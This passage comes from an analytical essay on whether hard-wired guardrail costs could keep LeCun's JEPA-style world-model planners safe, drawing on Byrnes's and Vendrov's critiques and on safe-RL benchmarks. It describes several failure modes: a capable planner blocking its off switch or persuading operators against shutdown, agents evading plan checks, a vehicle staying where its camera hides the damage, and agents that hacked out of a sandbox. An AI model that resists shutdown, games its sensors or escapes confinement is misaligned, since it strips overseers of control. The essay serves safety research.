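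The reply is that the learned variables change as the agent learns, while the cost function has to stay the same. Suppose a variable in the latent state rises whenever someone nearby is in pain, and the guardrail assigns a cost to high values of that variable. If further training moves the information to a different variable, the guardrail will no longer detect pain, even though its code hasn't changed.

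A designer could freeze the encoder as well, but then the agent could never learn to recognise a new kind of hazard. Updating the guardrail along with the encoder would keep the two matched, but the guardrail would no longer be immutable. LEAP avoids this problem because Pham and Bera freeze the encoder, the predictor and the decoder that translates latent states into numerical descriptions. That works for a robot that only pushes the same block, but LeCun wants agents that keep learning.

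Another suggestion is to take a model already trained on a large amount of video and use a modest number of labelled examples to train a simple classifier that recognises human feelings from its embeddings. Byrnes agrees that this would be the sensible way to train the network, but he doesn't think training is the hard part. The classifier would still have to judge the drugged patients. He guesses that the human equivalent of an intrinsic cost would take only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but nobody knows what those lines are.

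In the Harvard slides, LeCun briefly proposes solving the alignment problem through trial and error and testing in sandboxed systems (computing environments closed off from the outside world). LeCun adds that people have long experience of designing objectives for human and superhuman entities through lawmaking. The comparison is fair, but it supports the critics at least as much as LeCun. Legislatures amend laws when someone finds a loophole, and courts decide what a vague word means in cases nobody foresaw. An immutable function allows neither kind of correction unless its designers can replace it, and a planner with a reason to resist being switched off would also have a reason to resist having its function replaced.

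Byrnes's reconstruction is a guess, and LeCun may have something better in mind. But in the same slides, LeCun lists learning the cost module among the problems still to solve, and suggests giving a low cost to trajectories the system has observed. So he seems to expect that a designer would learn at least part of the cost from examples, which would bring back the errors in unfamiliar situations that hard-wiring was supposed to remove.

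Byrnes objects most strongly to treating this as a detail for later. He compares it to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that devotes a few sentences to whether the species will care about people. His objection seems about right for the systems LeCun has in mind, which LeCun expects to surpass human intelligence eventually, though it would be an overreaction for a robot arm in a laboratory.

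### Inspecting plans before the agent acts

Ivan Vendrov, who analysed the architecture soon after LeCun published it, is more hopeful about its explicit planning. The agent plans with a model that only makes predictions, so people could check the predicted states for a catastrophe before the agent acts. LAMBDA's trained policy doesn't allow this check, because it picks each action without a plan.

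This advantage depends on whether people can interpret the predicted states. SafeDreamer's decoder turns them into images, but a JEPA has no image decoder, so people would have to work out what its embeddings mean. Vendrov thinks this is feasible. A more pessimistic view is that it would be extraordinarily hard, though still easier than with other kinds of AI. Vendrov also acknowledges that a powerful enough agent could learn how the checks work and avoid them.

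His other conclusions are less favourable to LeCun's design. Most of the system's intelligence goes into the world model while its drives stay simple, so whether it behaves safely depends on how the parts interact, which is hard to predict before building it. The configurator is very important because it is the only part through which people could change the agent's goals, but LeCun barely specifies it. If developers trained the modules together, the world model or the configurator might also learn policies of its own. The agent could then act in ways that bypass the cost module, and it would no longer be "safe by construction".

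Vendrov expects safety to depend largely on how much power the people deploying such a system give it, how far ahead they let it plan, and how carefully they check its plans. He expects the cost of these checks to follow a rule of thumb from computing, that each additional nine of reliability costs ten times as much. By that rule, 99.99% reliability would cost 100 times as much as 99%. Testing alone already scales this way, since ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many episodes without a failure.

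### From the benchmarks to guardrails

LAMBDA and SafeDreamer kept costs low by scoring predicted states, and LeCun's planner would score predicted states too. Concluding that guardrails would keep a capable planner safe requires several further premises:

| Premise | In the benchmarks | With a hard-wired guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| A safety score on predicted states can reduce harm without ruining the task | True for simple, frequent, visible hazards | Probably also true for such hazards |
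| The agent can score danger correctly before causing harm | False: it learned the cost from thousands of unsafe steps | Partly true: it knows the rule but must still learn to recognise and predict the danger |
| Occasional harm is acceptable | True: the harm is minor and the episode restarts | False for serious harm |
| A low average cost is enough | True by definition of the limit | Unnecessary if the guardrail excludes every predicted violation |
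| The agent can't influence its safety score | True: the simulator computes the cost | True of the function, false of its input |
| The agent doesn't anticipate correction | True: nobody intervenes | Unknown |

The first premise has good support. SafeDreamer reached nearly zero cost in several tasks while earning about as much reward as agents that ignored cost. This shows that a score computed from learned latent states can steer behaviour, which was previously open to doubt. The hazards in these tasks were things like coloured circles on the floor, which the robot met constantly and could usually see. A similar world model failed badly in experiments with hot wax and an opaque bottle, where the camera could not see the hazard.

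Hard-wiring would make a real difference to the second premise. SafeDreamer's cost predictor has to learn from unsafe steps that entering a circle is bad, whereas LeCun's robot would have a penalty for hitting people built in from the start. It would still have to recognise people and predict their movements, but it could learn both from harmless observation. V-JEPA 2, a video model that Meta trained with LeCun's approach, learned from a million hours of unlabelled video, according to LeCun's Brown slides. A model like that can learn what a pedestrian looks like, but it is less likely to learn exactly how a heavy robot skids on a wet floor. This is why ActSafe needs a safe starting policy even when it is given the cost function.

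Later training can also degrade a learned cost predictor, especially as unsafe examples become rarer, but it doesn't change a hard-wired function. The hard-wired function makes no random errors of its own for the planner to exploit.

The guardrail could also prevent violations entirely instead of only keeping their average low. Huang and colleagues were able to set SafeDreamer's limit to zero once they calculated the cost from predicted readings instead of learning it. A hard-wired guardrail could probably also use a limit of zero wherever the predicted state contains quantities with a known meaning.

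It can't make serious harm repeatable, however. LAMBDA took about 34,000 unsafe steps while learning PointGoal1, and the robot was none the worse for it. If a single violation is a disaster, even a very small error rate adds up, and LeCun's formula for language models applies to his planner as well. Suppose the planner makes ten decisions a second, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a violation that the model failed to predict. The probability of getting through an hour without one is

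$$(1 - 0.00001)^{36{,}000} \approx 70\%.$$

The calculation assumes independent errors, which is too simple for both kinds of system. Replanning also lets the planner correct many of its mistakes, though it can't undo a collision.

### Influencing the input and avoiding correction

In Safety Gym, the simulator computes the cost from the true positions of the objects, and the robot can't change that calculation. A real-world guardrail has no access to true positions and has to rely on sensors. Even if the agent can't change the cost function, its actions affect what the sensors detect and therefore the function's input.

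Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy's simulated vehicle learned to stay in a hot zone where its camera images never revealed the damage. It did so without foresight or any intention to deceive. A more capable planner would have more ways to reach states that only look safe, such as pointing its camera elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues observe that a model's evaluation of behaviour is less useful if the model isn't sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates, and they warn that parts that share representations and data can fail together. In LeCun's design, the world model that predicts whether a plan will succeed also supplies the states that the guardrail scores. If the world model wrongly predicts a clear path, the plan looks both effective and safe. A separate force or temperature sensor would independently check the present state, but no sensor measures the future states that a planner has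 to compare.

A related problem is that LeCun's diagrams put guardrails at every level of his hierarchy of planners, but he doesn't explain how to divide them up. According to the Brown slides, higher levels predict further ahead but in less detail. In the trip to Paris, the upper level chooses a taxi to the airport, and its representation of that choice presumably contains no pedestrians. "Don't run people over" would therefore have to work at the lowest level, where predictions reach only a short way ahead. A guardrail like submission to humans might need the upper levels, because defying someone can take a long series of individually harmless actions.

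The benchmarks don't measure how agents respond to correction, because their environments include no operator. Suppose an operator is about to switch off a robot 4 metres from its goal, and the robot could block the switch and finish the task. If the score is the remaining distance, so that lower is better, and there is no guardrail against interfering, accepting the shutdown scores 4 and blocking it scores 0. A planner that looks 15 steps ahead and doesn't represent the operator can't discover that blocking scores better, but one with a good model of people can.

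LeCun's "submission to humans" guardrail is presumably meant to assign a high cost to blocking the off switch. It would then have to recognise every way of preventing a shutdown, including talking the operator out of it or hiding the fault that would have prompted it. This part of his proposal has the most at stake, and LAMBDA and SafeDreamer provide no evidence on whether it would work.

### Does greater capability help?

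A more capable planner can have a more accurate world model, which helps with any harm the guardrail covers. When the model predicts the robot's movements more accurately, the guardrail scores states closer to the ones that will occur. Jia and colleagues found that more search improved results when the world model was accurate and did little or nothing when it wasn't, so prediction and search need to improve together.

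Byrnes's criticism doesn't weaken as world models improve, because better prediction doesn't help with harms that the guardrail omits. Suppose a guardrail penalizes a car for hitting a pedestrian, but not for swerving and causing another car to hit one. A perfect model would predict the second collision, which a poor model might miss, but the guardrail still wouldn't penalize it, so the planner would swerve if that were quicker. A planner with a better model could even do more harm, because it can find more elaborate plans that satisfy the guardrail as written.

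A more powerful search is also more likely to exploit any remaining errors. Pham and Bera's planner searched more effectively than the usual one and still succeeded more often, but its search started close to recorded actions, and a planner limited to familiar actions is easier to keep safe.

That restriction makes a capable system less useful. Byrnes sees some promise in penalising unfamiliar plans, but he expects the obvious versions to stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. This happened on a small scale in CAP, where the highest setting of the uncertainty penalty made the agent too cautious to learn its task. LeCun's Harvard slides list planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem, and describe the task as "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space".

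Recent incidents give some direct evidence about capable agents, but not about guardrail costs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." LeCun blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes and called such incidents totally preventable.

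He repeated the argument in Seoul on October 12. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that he said the incidents mainly exposed flaws in existing protections, and that better system architecture and safety engineering can control the risk. 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026), a Korean report, says that at the same event he called an AI takeover science fiction and said developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He also said there that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This is hard to reconcile with the Harvard slides, which call such models uncontrollable and ask for safety "by design, not by fine-tuning".

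LeCun's explanation of the hacking may well be right. If it is, the reward was misspecified, because the agents' objective didn't include staying inside the sandbox, which their designers took for granted. That would support part of his proposal. An agent confined by a sandbox may still have reasons to look for a way out. A guardrail cost on leaving would remove those reasons because it would be part of the planner's objective.

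But the explanation also supports Byrnes. An agent that does exactly what its designers specified is dangerous whenever they forget something, and LeCun's planner would follow its objectives just as literally. The incident also raises a problem for LeCun's approach to alignment, which is to get the guardrails right by trial and error in sandboxes. By his own account, one of the leading AI companies couldn't build a secure sandbox.

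### Have JEPA planners used guardrail costs?

LeCun's general diagrams still include guardrail costs, but the planners that he and his colleagues have built don't appear to use them. In his Brown slides, the general diagram applies guardrail costs to every predicted state. A later diagram shows how a robot plans with DINO-WM, a world model that predicts image features. The only objective in that diagram is the distance between the final predicted state and the target.

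V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the effects of a robot's actions, seems similar. Its abstract, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces, describes planning from images of the goal without task-specific reward, and mentions no safety term. Picking up and moving objects in a laboratory may not need one, so the robot's successes provide little evidence about guardrails.

LeWorldModel's usual planner minimises only the distance to the goal in latent space. LEAP adds a second term, but both terms concern the goal and cover only the last two of the five predicted steps, so neither would penalise the robot for passing through a forbidden area on the way. LEAP also carries out all five predicted steps (25 simulator steps) before it observes the world again. A trial lasts at most 50 simulator steps, so the planner can correct itself only once. Pham and Bera's only hard restriction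 is on the size of the robot's actions, which limits how hard the robot pushes, whatever it is pushing.

Other researchers have added safety tests to JEPA models. The good results of JEPA-Shield, for instance, suggest that a planner can apply a guardrail to a JEPA's predictions once separate learned models have given those predictions a physical meaning. They also confirm that both these models and the guardrail function have to be right.

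LEAP would be convenient for testing LeCun's claim directly because its decoder already turns predicted latent states into numerical descriptions. Researchers could mark a forbidden area in the block-pushing task and apply a fixed guardrail function to the decoded positions at every predicted step. They could then count how often the block actually enters the area as they increase the amount of search, and again after training the encoder further. This would show whether a hard-wired guardrail keeps working when the planner gets stronger and when the representation it depends on changes.
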